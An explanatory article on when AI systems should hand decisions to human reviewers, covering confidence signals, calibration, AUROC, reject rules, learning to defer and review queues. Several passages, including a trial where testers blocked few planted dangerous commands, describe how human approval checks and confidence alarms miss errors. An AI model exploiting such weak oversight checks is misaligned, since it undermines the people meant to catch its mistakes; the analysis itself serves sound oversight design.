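# Handing uncertain AI decisions to people, and why confidence-based alarms miss errors

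## The decision to hand a case to a person

Escalation means passing a decision from an automated system to a person before the decision takes effect. A lender's software may approve most applications itself and send the rest to an underwriter, and a program that screens online comments may leave the doubtful ones to a moderator. Organisations do this because people are slow and expensive, while an unsupervised system makes mistakes that nobody catches. They hope the system can pick out the cases it is likely to get wrong, so that people need to review only those.

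Research on handing uncertain cases to a person goes by several names, including the reject option, selective prediction and learning to defer. Much of the recent work concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots, because companies now run them as agents that look things up, use software tools and complete long tasks with little supervision.

### From prediction to reviewer

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) describes the procedure in its simplest form. The system first makes a prediction, for instance that a lender will approve a $12,000 loan to an applicant with a credit score of 712. It then estimates the probability that this prediction is right. If the estimate reaches a fixed threshold, the system acts on its prediction. Otherwise it escalates the case to a human reviewer, who decides instead. The right threshold depends on how much worse a mistake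 is than a review.

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) follows the same steps in more realistic medical work. It gave 16 agent systems 750 audit questions about hospital records. One type of question asks whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent has to find the patient's baseline creatinine (a blood measure of kidney function), the time of the scan and the later readings, and then apply the clinical criteria. It returns a verdict and a percentage for how sure it is. If the percentage reaches a set threshold, the verdict stands; otherwise, the case goes to a clinician. One permitted verdict is "indeterminate", which is correct when the record does not settle the question. That verdict does not itself send the case to a clinician. Because the threshold applies only after the agent finishes, the researchers could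 test many thresholds on one saved set of answers.

Breast screening can also divide cases between AI and people without using a language model. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of ways to fit AI into mammography, describes a simulation that sent examinations with a risk score above 3 to two readers and cleared the rest without a radiologist. The researchers chose the cut-off in advance to remove about half of the examinations from the readers' workload. The score measures how suspicious an image looks, so a low score also indicates confidence that there is no cancer. The only possible mistake among the cleared examinations is therefore a missed cancer.

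### Where the confidence number comes from

A confidence signal is any number a system produces to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) sorts 27 methods for getting one from a language model into three families.

- **Output probability.** A model writes in small pieces of text called tokens and gives each a probability in light of what comes before. Multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens, usually with a correction for length, gives a score for the whole answer.
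- **Stated percentage.** The prompt asks the model how sure it is, and the model writes a number.
- **Agreement among repeated answers.** The user puts the same question many times, with some randomness in the model's output, and takes the share of replies that match the commonest one. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed sets of 50 replies, so 40 matching replies give a score of 0.8.

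Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) note in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model's output probabilities can be trustworthy while its stated percentages are not, or the reverse. Stated percentages can also be coarse. In the clinical audits, Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five different values, which left very few places to set a threshold, and no threshold met the researchers' requirement except one that sent every case for review.

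### A thousand decisions

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and 100 of them are wrong. A confidence-based alarm, which sounds whenever the confidence signal falls below the threshold, flags 150 decisions. Of these, 60 are wrong.

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Escalated | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Passed | 40 | 810 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The alarm catches 60 of the 100 errors. The other 40 are misses, errors that set off no alarm. The alarm also flags 90 correct decisions. These false alarms make up 10% of all correct decisions but 60% of all alarms. The alarm's predictive value, the share of alarms that point to a real error, is therefore 40%. The 150 flagged decisions contain 60 errors, while 150 decisions picked at random would contain only about 15.

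Coverage is the share of cases the system decides without a person, here 85%. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) pairs it with the error rate among the decisions the system makes alone, here 40 out of 850, or 4.7%. Raising the threshold reduces coverage or leaves it unchanged. If the signal helps distinguish correct decisions from wrong ones, the error rate falls as well.

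Each of the 40 misses is a wrong decision made with confidence above the threshold. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) call such errors "unknown unknowns" in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*. In their example, a program learns to tell cats from dogs using pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour alone separates the two groups, so the program may learn only colour and then label every white dog a cat with high confidence. Similarly, the 40 misses may fall mostly on one kind of applicant or patient instead of being spread evenly over the 850 decisions.

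*Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) describes a system that got about 1,425 of some 5,000 cases wrong when it decided all of them. A verification layer deferred about 1,385 cases, including about 861 of the errors, so it caught about 60% of them, as in the invented example. But this system was much weaker to begin with, and about 564 errors remained among the cases that were not deferred. The error rate in those cases was close to 16%, against 4.7% in the invented example, so the catch rate alone is a poor guide to how safe the remaining decisions are.

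### Calibration and discrimination

A system is calibrated when its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well a signal separates wrong answers from right ones. A system can have either without the other. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) imagine a system that attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. Likewise, if the system with 1,000 decisions reported 90% every time, it would be perfectly calibrated, but any threshold would escalate either every decision or none.

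*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) makes the converse point that confidence scores can rank answers perfectly and still be badly inflated. If every right answer gets 99% and every wrong one gets 97%, the scores are meaningless as probabilities, but a threshold of 98% would catch every error. An alarm depends on this ranking, so calibration alone is not enough, although it matters to anyone who wants to read the threshold as a probability.

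The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5, and a value of 1 means that every right answer ranks above every wrong one.

For the 1,000 decisions, pairing each of the 100 wrong ones with each of the 900 right ones gives 90,000 pairs from which to calculate the alarm's AUROC. If the signal is treated as having only two levels, flagged and passed, the alarm flags the wrong decision and passes the right one in 48,600 pairs and does the opposite in 3,600. The remaining 37,800 pairs are ties, which each count as half, adding 18,900. The AUROC is therefore (48,600 + 18,900) / 90,000 = 0.75.

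In Yona and colleagues' review of the literature, most AUROC values for factual questions fall between 0.70 and 0.85. In their simulation, a system with an AUROC of 0.71 and a 25% error rate has to withhold 52% of its correct answers to bring the error rate down to 5%. At 0.85 it still withholds about 28%, and the share withheld drops below 5% only from an AUROC of about 0.95. When a reviewer is available, these correct answers are not lost, but they become false alarms that somebody has to read.

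A model's AUROC also depends on how its confidence is measured. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the text placed before each answer when measuring its output probability. The average AUROC was 0.57 when that text was a bare question and 0.76 when it was the prompt that had produced the answer. The models' stated confidence percentages scored 0.70 throughout, so which signal did better depended on the preceding text.

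### Two questions for the evidence

Does the alarm sound on the right cases? And does the person who receives them do better than the system? Chatrath and colleagues keep the two apart in a formula for the reliability of the whole arrangement:

reliability = coverage × accuracy on passed cases + escalated share × reviewer's accuracy on escalated cases

In the example, the cases that aren't escalated contribute 810 correct decisions regardless of the reviewer. A reviewer who gets all 150 escalated cases right brings the total to 960, and one who gets 90% right brings it to 945. The system was right on 90 of the 150, or 60%, so a reviewer who approves whatever it proposed leaves the total at 900, the same as with no review. A reviewer who gets fewer than 60% right lowers the total. A reviewer's accuracy on ordinary cases may not predict their accuracy on escalated ones, because the alarm selects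 cases that may be unusually hard.

Most evidence on the first question comes from tests with known answers, because in live use people usually don't know which of the passed decisions were wrong. The results differ widely. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports an average AUROC of about 0.81 for two Qwen3 models over seven sets of questions. *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) covers 17,420 judgments that 13 models made of their own answers, and found average confidence only 0.005 higher for correct judgments than for incorrect ones. In 21 of 52 combinations of model and test, confidence was higher for the incorrect ones. These results do not flatly contradict each other, because the papers used different models and tasks, and a tiny average gap can hide some ranking ability when most of the confidence scores are close together. Agreement among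 repeated answers can also miss errors. Ding found that GPT-4.1, by now an old model, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of its graduate-level science cases, and 48% of those high-agreement answers were wrong.

In the clinical audits, such differences affected how many staff were needed for review. Stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.56 and 0.71 across the 16 systems. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but to meet a reliability target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 needed it for 29.6%. Comparisons at a single target are noisy because a system with few usable thresholds may overshoot the target, and one system needed more review than another despite having a better AUROC. Accident investigations and industrial alarm records also provide evidence on the first question,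 from real operation instead of tests.

Answering the second question requires testing people, but many studies assume how they will perform instead. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that clinicians would get 90% of escalated audits right; no clinician reviewed them for the study. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested a related assumption, that people who are told the AI has handed them a case decide as they would without AI. They gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. For the conditions the AI tended to get wrong, clinicians working alone failed to give a needed treatment 31% of the time, compared with 42% when they were told on screen that the model had deferred to them. The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, so a poor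 alarm cannot explain the difference.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a trial of a coding agent that asks users to approve commands before it runs them. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the agent, slipped one plainly dangerous command into the requests that each of 1,053 paid testers saw. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Early in a session, testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands, but after 50 or more requests they blocked about 5%. Anthropic was evaluating its own product, the testers had no code of their own at stake, and answering a stream of mostly routine requests is a different job from reviewing a few selected cases. If the decline over a session carries over to other work, frequent false alarms would also make people worse at reviewing the cases they are sent.

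## Theory of when handing over pays

Sending a case to a person is worthwhile when the harm it prevents, on average, outweighs the effort of the review. This comparison gives a simple threshold, an early version of which comes from 1950s work on character-reading machines. The threshold changes when reviewers make mistakes or have more cases than they can handle.

### The cost rule

Let a review cost c and an uncaught error cost C, and suppose for now that the reviewer is always right. If the system has probability p of being right, acting on its prediction costs (1 − p) × C on average. Escalating costs c whatever the answer turns out to be. Escalation is cheaper when (1 − p) × C is greater than c, which rearranges to:

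escalate when p < 1 − c/C

If an error costs four times as much as a review, the system should hand a decision to a person when its confidence is below 75%. At 70% confidence, acting has an expected cost of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 reviews, so a review costs less. At 80%, the expected cost is 0.8 reviews, so the system should act. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, and it rises to 99% if an error costs as much as 100 reviews.

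DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that for a calibrated system this is the only threshold that minimises expected cost. They also show that expected cost grows with the size of a consistent bias in either direction. A system that always overstates its chances by 10 points reports 75% when the truth is 65%, so it acts alone on cases between 65% and 75% that it should have escalated. Acting on the worst of these costs 1.4 times as much as a review on average. A system that always understates its chances by 10 points escalates cases between 75% and 85% that it should have handled alone. Acting on these would have cost as little as 0.6 times as much as a review on average. Language models that decide when to escalate often use thresholds quite different from the one the costs imply.

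### Chow's reject rule

The rule derives from the work of C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) considered machines that had to read characters degraded by poor printing and electrical noise. The machine could name a character or reject it. Chow weighted each outcome by its consequences and looked for the system with the lowest expected total weight. Alternatively, Chow minimised the error rate for a given rejection rate, which suits an operator who knows how many rejects the staff can handle.

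Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), gave the optimum rejection rule and a general relation between errors and rejections. It showed that the error rate can be calculated from the share of cases the machine rejects at each threshold. Suppose raising the threshold slightly above 80% rejects another 100 cases. Each had about a 20% chance of being wrong, so the change removes about 20 errors. Adding up such steps gives the error rate without anyone checking an answer, provided the probabilities are right.

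For a yes-or-no question, the rule rejects cases where the probability of yes falls in a middle range. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which the penalty for a rejection is a fifth of the penalty for an error. The system answers yes when the probability of yes is above 0.8, answers no when it is below 0.2, and rejects everything between. A probability of 0.88 leads to the same decision as 0.96. A confidence signal therefore has to be accurate near the thresholds, and mistakes elsewhere do no harm unless they move a case across one.

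Chow's rule assumes correct probabilities, but real systems have to estimate them. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimates are inaccurate. It proposes separate thresholds for different classes and reports better results with them on remote-sensing images. Similarly, if a lender's software was overconfident about approvals but accurate about refusals, the lender could require more confidence for approvals than for refusals.

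*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for withholding an answer. A case may be ambiguous, because the available information doesn't settle it or because the model is too simple to capture the pattern. Or it may be novel, which means it is very different from the training data, perhaps because a sensor has broken. Chow's rule handles ambiguity well when the probabilities are right, but in a novel case the probability estimate may be wrong. A common remedy is a separate filter that compares each case with the training data before it reaches the model. The filter doesn't rely on the model's confidence, but it can't tell which familiar-looking cases the model gets wrong.

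### Reviewers who make mistakes

Now suppose the reviewer gets a share h of cases wrong. Escalating costs c for the review plus h × C for the errors that survive it, and the rule becomes:

escalate when p < 1 − c/C − h

If an error costs four times as much as a review and the reviewer is wrong 10% of the time, the threshold falls from 75% to 65%. Escalation is worthwhile when the system's chance of error exceeds the reviewer's by more than c/C, which is 25 percentage points here. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that when reviews are free, the system should defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right. They note that their analysis can easily include a charge for each query, and adding one gives the rule above.

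In practice h is rarely the same for every case. A blurred scan or a contradictory file is hard for both people and software. Suppose the system has a 35% chance of being wrong about one applicant and the reviewer has a 5% chance. The difference is 30 points, so the case should go to the reviewer. For a second applicant, the system's chance of error is 50% and the reviewer's is 30%. The difference is only 20 points, so the system should act, even though it is less sure than it was about the first applicant. No single confidence threshold can get both cases right, because any threshold that escalates the first also escalates the second. If reviewers and the system find the same cases hard, the most useful cases to send may be those where the system has middling confidence. The hardest cases may need something else, such as another medical test.

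Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*. They want an agent to ask for help as rarely as possible while limiting how often it acts alone when help would have improved its output. They prove that the best policy is to ask when the probability that help would improve the output exceeds a threshold. For questions with a checkable answer, that probability is the chance that the agent is wrong alone and right with help. Their measure counts no benefit when help spoils a correct answer, whereas the cost rule counts a loss. The two can therefore give different results where reviewers often overturn correct decisions.

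### The thousand decisions with costs

In the earlier example of 1,000 decisions, the alarm flags 150 and catches 60 of the 100 errors. Suppose each review costs 1 and each uncaught error costs 4. With no review, the 100 errors cost 400. Reviewing everything costs 1,000, even if the reviewers never miss an error. Reviewing only the flagged decisions costs 150, and the 40 unflagged errors cost another 160, for a total of 310.

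That total assumes that reviewers catch every flagged error. Each error they miss adds 4, so if they catch a share k of the 60, the total is 550 − 240k. At 80% it is 358, and at 50% it is 430, which is worse than no review. The total drops below 400 only when reviewers catch more than 62.5% of the flagged errors.

The break-even catch rate follows from two numbers:

break-even catch rate = (c/C) / predictive value of the alarm

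Here it is 0.25 / 0.40 = 62.5%. If fewer than 25% of the alarms pointed to a real error, even perfect reviewers could not make this arrangement worthwhile. Picking decisions at random would fail because only 10% of them are wrong.

The next table keeps the same alarm and changes the cost of an error. The totals assume that reviewers catch every error they see.

| Cost of an error, in reviews | No review | Flagged cases only | Review everything | Break-even catch rate |
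|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 200 | 230 | 1,000 | none |
| 4 | 400 | 310 | 1,000 | 62.5% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 550 | 1,000 | 25% |
| 25 | 2,500 | 1,150 | 1,000 | 10% |

Reviewing the 150 flagged cases finds 60 errors, so it is worthwhile if an error costs more than 2.5 reviews. The 850 passed cases contain 40 errors, so a person should review every case if an error costs more than 21.25 reviews, at which point the alarm saves no work. These thresholds rise if reviewers miss errors. If they caught only 13.6% of the flagged errors, the rate at which testers blocked dangerous commands in Anthropic's trial, reviewing the flagged cases would be worthwhile only if an error cost more than about 18 reviews.

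All these figures assume that reviewers leave the 90 correct flagged decisions alone. If they overturn 10% of those, the nine new errors add 36 to the total, and the break-even catch rate at a cost of 4 rises from 62.5% to 77.5%. If they overturn 25%, review is no better than no review, even if they catch all 60 errors. This calculation therefore requires trials to report how many correct decisions reviewers overturned, as well as how many errors they caught.

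### Trading coverage for a lower error rate

Organisations often can't measure the cost of a review and the harm from an error in the same units. A hospital knows what an hour of a clinician's time costs but may have no agreed price for a missed diagnosis. Selective classification avoids the need to compare them. An organisation can set a maximum error rate for the decisions the system makes alone, then maximise coverage, the share of cases the system decides alone. Or it can fix the coverage, perhaps because it has a set number of reviewers, and minimise the error rate.

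*Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) proves that both approaches lead to the same kind of policy as Chow's costs. The system makes its best prediction, works out the expected loss from acting on it, and escalates the case if that loss is above a cut-off. To hit the target exactly, it may have to choose at random which cases at the cut-off to escalate. A review budget therefore implies a judgment about how bad an error is compared with a review, even if nobody has stated one. If the last case that fits into the budget has a 20% chance of being wrong, the hospital is acting as if one error were as bad as five reviews.

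If an organisation sets a target error rate or coverage, the signal only has to rank the cases correctly. The organisation can then find the cut-off from a sample of cases with known answers.

Raising the threshold can lower the error rate among passed decisions and still increase the total cost. Suppose a higher threshold in the example escalates another 100 decisions, 15 of them wrong. Coverage falls from 85% to 75%, and the error rate among passed decisions falls from 4.7% to 3.3%. But the extra reviews cost 100 and prevent errors that would have cost 60, so the total cost rises from 310 to 350.

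Researchers often plot the error rate at every coverage and report the area under the curve. Franc and colleagues interpret this area as the expected error rate when coverage is picked at random. Chatrath and colleagues point out that the area also depends on the system's overall accuracy. A more accurate system can therefore have a smaller area even if its confidence is worse at identifying its mistakes, so they report AUROC as well.

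### Learning to defer

A threshold on the system's confidence does not reflect who will receive the case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, introduced learning to defer, which trains the system on the expert's decisions as well as the true answers. The training loss counts the system's errors on the cases it keeps and the expert's errors on the cases it passes on. They prove that the older reject option is the special case of an expert who does equally well on every case. Their example is a program that detects melanoma but is poor at spotting the non-pigmented kind. If the doctor is even worse at spotting it, the program should keep those cases despite its low confidence.

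Madras and colleagues tested the idea on the task of predicting which criminal defendants would reoffend. The expert was a second program with some extra information. To make it unreliable, they flipped its predictions about people below the average age with 30% probability. The expert was then less accurate overall than the system, but the best combinations of the two were more accurate than either alone. A system trained without regard to the expert gained little from handing cases over, and the first 10% of cases it handed over were not much better choices than the last 10%. With learning to defer, accuracy kept improving until the system had handed over about 40% of cases. It had learned to hand over more of the older defendants, on whom the expert was reliable. A confidence threshold cannot do this, because it depends only on the system's own score.

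Mozannar and Sontag use a constructed example to show another advantage of training the two together. The data contain two groups, and the expert is perfect on the larger one. The system can only draw a straight line between its two answers, and no single line works for both groups. Trained alone, it fits a line that does badly on both. Trained with the expert, it can leave the larger group to the expert and learn the smaller one properly. In 200 simulated trials of a similar set-up, joint training gained an average of 6.4 percentage points over a method that trained the system separately and then compared its confidence with the expert's.

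The gain was smaller on real photographs. Mozannar and Sontag simulated an average person by drawing from labels that about fifty people had given each picture, and this simulated person was right 95.2% of the time. The jointly trained combination was right 96.3% of the time and classified 52% of the pictures without the person. The method that compared separate confidence estimates was right 95.1% of the time and classified 79% without the person. Joint training therefore made about 1.2 fewer errors per 100 pictures but sent about 28 more of them to the person, so it is better only if avoiding one error is worth more than about 23 extra reviews. However, the training did not penalize reviews, and a version that did might defer less.

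Joint training matters less when the system can already learn the task well. In a test on offensive tweets with one simulated expert, it reached 92.9%, against 92.4% for the separate method. In the same experiments, Mozannar and Sontag found that combining the classifier with an expert widened the gap between how often tweets in African-American English and other tweets were wrongly flagged. The gap was 0.23 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for an expert built to be equally accurate on both groups, but 0.45 for the system that chose between them by confidence. Joint training did not significantly reduce that gap.

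Programs cannot easily minimise a raw count of errors in training, so later theory studies smoother formulas to minimise instead. Mozannar and Sontag proved that minimising their formula leads to the best deferral rule when the model can represent any rule. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that when the model can represent only some rules, minimising this formula or several of its successors may fail to find a solution in which the model and the expert together make no errors, even if one exists.

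Most of this work also treats the expert's accuracy as fixed. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models it as falling with workload. The paper draws on a study in which radiologists' recall, the share of cancers they found, dropped from 78% to 66% over 100 mammogram readings in a row. If catch rates in the 1,000-decision example fell by the same amount, the saving from selective review would shrink from about 37 to about 8.

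### When reviewers have a queue

Under the cost rule, a review costs the same however many cases are waiting. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. In its setup, a language model answers each query with some level of confidence, and the system either returns the answer or queues the query for human experts, who are always right. In the main experiments, an error costs 1 and a review 0.25, the same four-to-one ratio as above. Each waiting query adds a cost of 0.03 per round, and the queue holds at most eight. A new query arrives every round, but the experts have only a 35% chance of finishing a review in that time, so they can review at most about a third of the queries.

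The best policy still compares the expected loss from an error with the loss from deferring, which now includes the waiting that the extra query causes. With an empty queue, a deferred query waits about 1.9 further rounds on average. This adds about 0.06 to the 0.25 for the review, so deferral is better only if the answer has less than about a 69% chance of being right, down from 75%. With seven queries ahead of it, the query waits about 22 rounds, which adds 0.66 and brings the total to 0.91. If no more queries arrived, the threshold would then be about 9%. The same answer may therefore be worth reviewing when the queue is short but not when it is long, whereas a fixed threshold would defer it in both cases.

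This policy requires the model's accuracy at each level of confidence, which is unknown at first. The system receives a query's correct answer only after it defers the query and an expert deals with it. Saketos and colleagues' algorithm keeps a deliberately low estimate of the accuracy at each level, which starts at zero and rises as reviews come in. It defers a query whenever the estimate for that query's confidence level is below the threshold for the current queue.

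Without this caution, a system that used the plain average would stop deferring at a confidence level if the first few reviews there all happened to find correct answers. It would then receive no more feedback about that level and never correct the error. In the experiments, a version of the algorithm that used plain averages failed in this way.

Saketos and colleagues measure performance by regret, the extra loss compared with a policy that knows every accuracy from the start. If each accuracy is clearly above or below the thresholds, regret grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of queries, so going from a thousand queries to a million roughly doubles the bound. In the worst case, regret grows roughly with the square root, so 100 times as many queries lead to about ten times the regret. In both cases, the extra loss per query shrinks towards zero. They prove that no algorithm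 can do much better in general. But the comparison policy sees the same confidence levels, so there can be many confident errors even when regret is low.

The tests used two small Qwen3 models and measured confidence by the agreement among 20 answers. On medical exam questions, agreement was a weak sign of correctness. Even when all 20 answers matched, the larger model was right 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. A policy that treated the share of matching answers as the probability of being correct had 20 to 65 times the regret of the best learning algorithm on these questions. On two sets of mathematics problems, where agreement was more informative, the same policy did about as well as the main algorithm over 100,000 queries.

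The model leaves out some difficulties of real review. It assumes that experts make no mistakes. If they did, the algorithm would learn false accuracies from their answers, and the threshold would also have to fall by their error rate. The model also assumes that queries arrive independently, whereas a blackout can make many robotaxis stop and call for help at once. Finally, Saketos and colleagues assume that the AI's accuracy at each confidence level never changes. Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm makes no such assumptions about the data, but it has to ask for help on a small random share of the cases it would otherwise handle alone, to keep measuring when help would have changed the answer.

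## Theory of what a system cannot detect about its own errors

A system calculates its confidence from the case and from what it learned in training. If a case it gets wrong looks exactly like one it gets right, both receive the same score, so any threshold escalates both or neither.

### What processing cannot add

*Do Not Trust a Model Because It is Confident* (Galici, Käser and colleagues, 2023) gives an invented example from teaching. A program uses students' activity on a course website to predict who will fail mathematics. Most students in its training data already knew the subject well, so those who spent little time on the course videos usually passed. A new student spends little time on them because the material is too hard. The program has no record of what students knew beforehand, so it confidently predicts a pass. The teachers offer no extra help, and the student fails.

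Suppose 100 students have the same record and 90 of them pass. The best estimate of each student's chance of passing is 90%, so no threshold on that estimate can pick out the ten who fail. Running the program again does not help either. When a language model answers the same question 50 times, every reply depends on the same text and training, plus random noise.

The data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, puts this limit in general terms. Let E record whether a decision is wrong, let X be everything the system has about the case, including its own answer, and let S be the confidence signal it calculates from X. Then:

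I(E; S) ≤ I(E; X)

The mutual information, I, measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A signal calculated from X cannot reveal more about the error than X does. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 decisions were wrong, which is 0.47 bits of uncertainty per decision. The alarm that flagged 150 decisions and caught 60 errors removes about 0.09 bits of that uncertainty. If X contains only 0.09 bits about the error, no other signal calculated from X can remove more, but if X contains 0.3 bits, a better signal is possible.

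The inequality sets a ceiling without showing how close a given alarm comes to it. A model turns its input into internal activations, H, and then turns those into a confidence signal, and it can lose information at both steps:

I(E; S) ≤ I(E; H) ≤ I(E; X)

A poor signal may therefore result from a poor input or from a failure to use a good input well. Many errors leave traces inside the model, so only testing an alarm can show what share of errors it catches.

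### Traces inside a model

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) borrows a distinction from neuroscience between first-order and second-order systems. In a first-order system, the signal that chooses the answer also supplies the confidence. If a model always gives its most probable answer, those same probabilities can show that the answer had weak support, but they can never favour a different one. A second-order system evaluates the finished answer separately, so the evaluation can contradict the choice. People do something similar when they cannot recall a name but recognise that a suggested one is wrong.

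The researchers found signs of a second-order system in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. It answered 75.5% of 7,227 trivia questions correctly. When shown its answers and asked whether each was correct, it accepted 98% of the right ones and 68% of the wrong ones. In 1,000 such questions, this check would catch about 78 of 245 errors and raise about 15 false alarms. Among the wrong answers, the model's stated confidence predicted which ones it would reject, but its output probabilities did not.

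Kumaran and colleagues then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the model's internal activations just after each answer. Among wrong answers, the probe was much better than any combination of outward signals at predicting which ones the model would reject. The model's internal state held information that its stated confidence did not capture. But the probe was predicting the model's own judgment of its answers, so this result does not show that it could find the 68% of errors that the model accepted.

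A sign of an error inside a model may also be a poor predictor of whether its final answer is wrong. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave small Qwen and Llama models arithmetic problems of two to four steps and planted a wrong intermediate result in some of them. Probes distinguished the altered problems from the clean ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.98 for every model, but were close to chance at predicting whether the planted mistake would lead to a wrong final answer. An alarm based on these probes would go off about as often when the model recovered from the mistake as when it didn't.

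When the alarm went off, telling the model to recheck its work made about as many correct answers wrong as it fixed. Generating several continuations instead and keeping the one with the least error-like activations worked better. On the largest model, this made no correct answers wrong, but it fixed only four.

### Why calibration is not enough

A perfectly calibrated signal can be useless, moderately useful or perfect as an alarm. The three signals below are all perfectly calibrated for the same 1,000 decisions, 100 of which are wrong.

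| Confidence reported | Errors found in 150 reviews | AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|
| 90% on every decision | about 15 | 0.50 |
| 60% on 150 decisions, 95.3% on 850 | 60 | 0.75 |
| 0% on 100 decisions, 100% on 900 | 100 | 1.00 |

The second signal is the alarm from the earlier example, with each group labelled by its actual accuracy.

Correcting a system's calibration may therefore not improve its alarm. A common method passes every score through the same increasing formula, which might turn 99% into 90% and 95% into 80%. The new percentages may match the system's actual accuracy more closely, but the cases stay in the same order, so a reviewer with time for 150 cases still receives the same 150.

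Calibration helps an organisation estimate how many errors it is missing. With the second signal, it can expect about 4.7% of the 850 passed decisions, or 40, to be wrong, although it cannot tell which ones. Confident errors are normal even in a perfectly calibrated system, so finding one does not prove that the percentages are wrong.

### Known and unknown unknowns

*Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) distinguishes unknown unknowns, which are a model's confident errors, from known unknowns, which are cases where the model has low confidence. The boundary depends on the confidence threshold below which decisions are escalated to a person. Raising the threshold turns some unknown unknowns into known unknowns, but it also escalates every correct decision with the same scores.

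Their example is a program that keeps advertisements off web pages containing hate speech. People commonly look for its mistakes by checking the pages it is least sure about. This finds many errors, but they are nearly all known unknowns. Checking random pages is very slow. If one page in 1,000 contains hate speech and the program misclassifies 5% of pages of each kind, a reviewer has to read about 20,000 pages to find one that it wrongly cleared. Those pages also include about 1,000 harmless ones that the program wrongly blocked.

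If the system misses a hateful page, ordinary use may never reveal the error. A cardholder eventually complains about a fraudulent charge, but an advertisement beside a hateful page may go unreported.

Attenberg and colleagues instead paid people to find pages that the program would misclassify, with larger rewards for mistakes it made with more confidence. About a quarter of the errors people found were pages that the program had rated harmless with 100% confidence. Many belonged to whole kinds of content that it had missed.

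### How confident errors arise

Gaps in the training data can leave a model relying on the wrong feature. The program that labels white dogs as cats ignores the shape of the nose and any whiskers, although each photograph shows them. A different program could catch these errors from the same photographs. Lakkaraju and colleagues rely on this possibility to search for confident errors. They group similar cases, have a person label a few, and concentrate on groups where they have already found mistakes. They point out that if the recorded features do not distinguish the errors from correct answers, no search method can do better than blind search.

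When conditions change, cases that look the same as earlier ones can turn out differently. Suppose interest rates rise, and borrowers who would once have repaid their loans begin to default. If the new applications look just like the old ones, comparing the two sets will not reveal the change. The lender will learn of it only from missed payments or economic news, and until then its software may report the same confidence as before.

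A false premise can lead to a wrong answer even if every later step is sound. In Goel and colleagues' problems, the model could have found the planted mistake by redoing the arithmetic. But if a nurse types 50 mg instead of 5 mg and both are plausible doses, the record alone may not show which is right.

Missing context has a similar effect. Wu and Xiao's *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) describes a distribution agreement that defines "Trademarks" as only the names listed in an exhibit. Another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. A model given only the reporting clause wrongly answered that the distributor had to report a similar name outside the list. It answered correctly when it was also given the definition. This kind of omission can happen in practice because many systems give a model only a few passages from a long document. In the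 paper's tests on commercial contracts, the retrieved passages included the relevant definition only 29% to 44% of the time.

They also wrote questions using invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 44% of the questions about redefined common words wrong, compared with 15% for words with their usual meaning. When the researchers asked each missed question ten more times, the model gave the same wrong answer all ten times on 41% of them. Neither agreement among answers nor stated confidence helped much in finding errors on the redefined words.

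Across all these questions, the model was 70% accurate without definitions and 97% accurate with the source's definitions. When it first wrote its own explanation of each term, it was only 71% accurate, because its explanations fixed 86 errors but made 79 correct answers wrong. The information argument predicts this result, since the source's definition adds information to the input, while the model's explanation only reworks information it already has.

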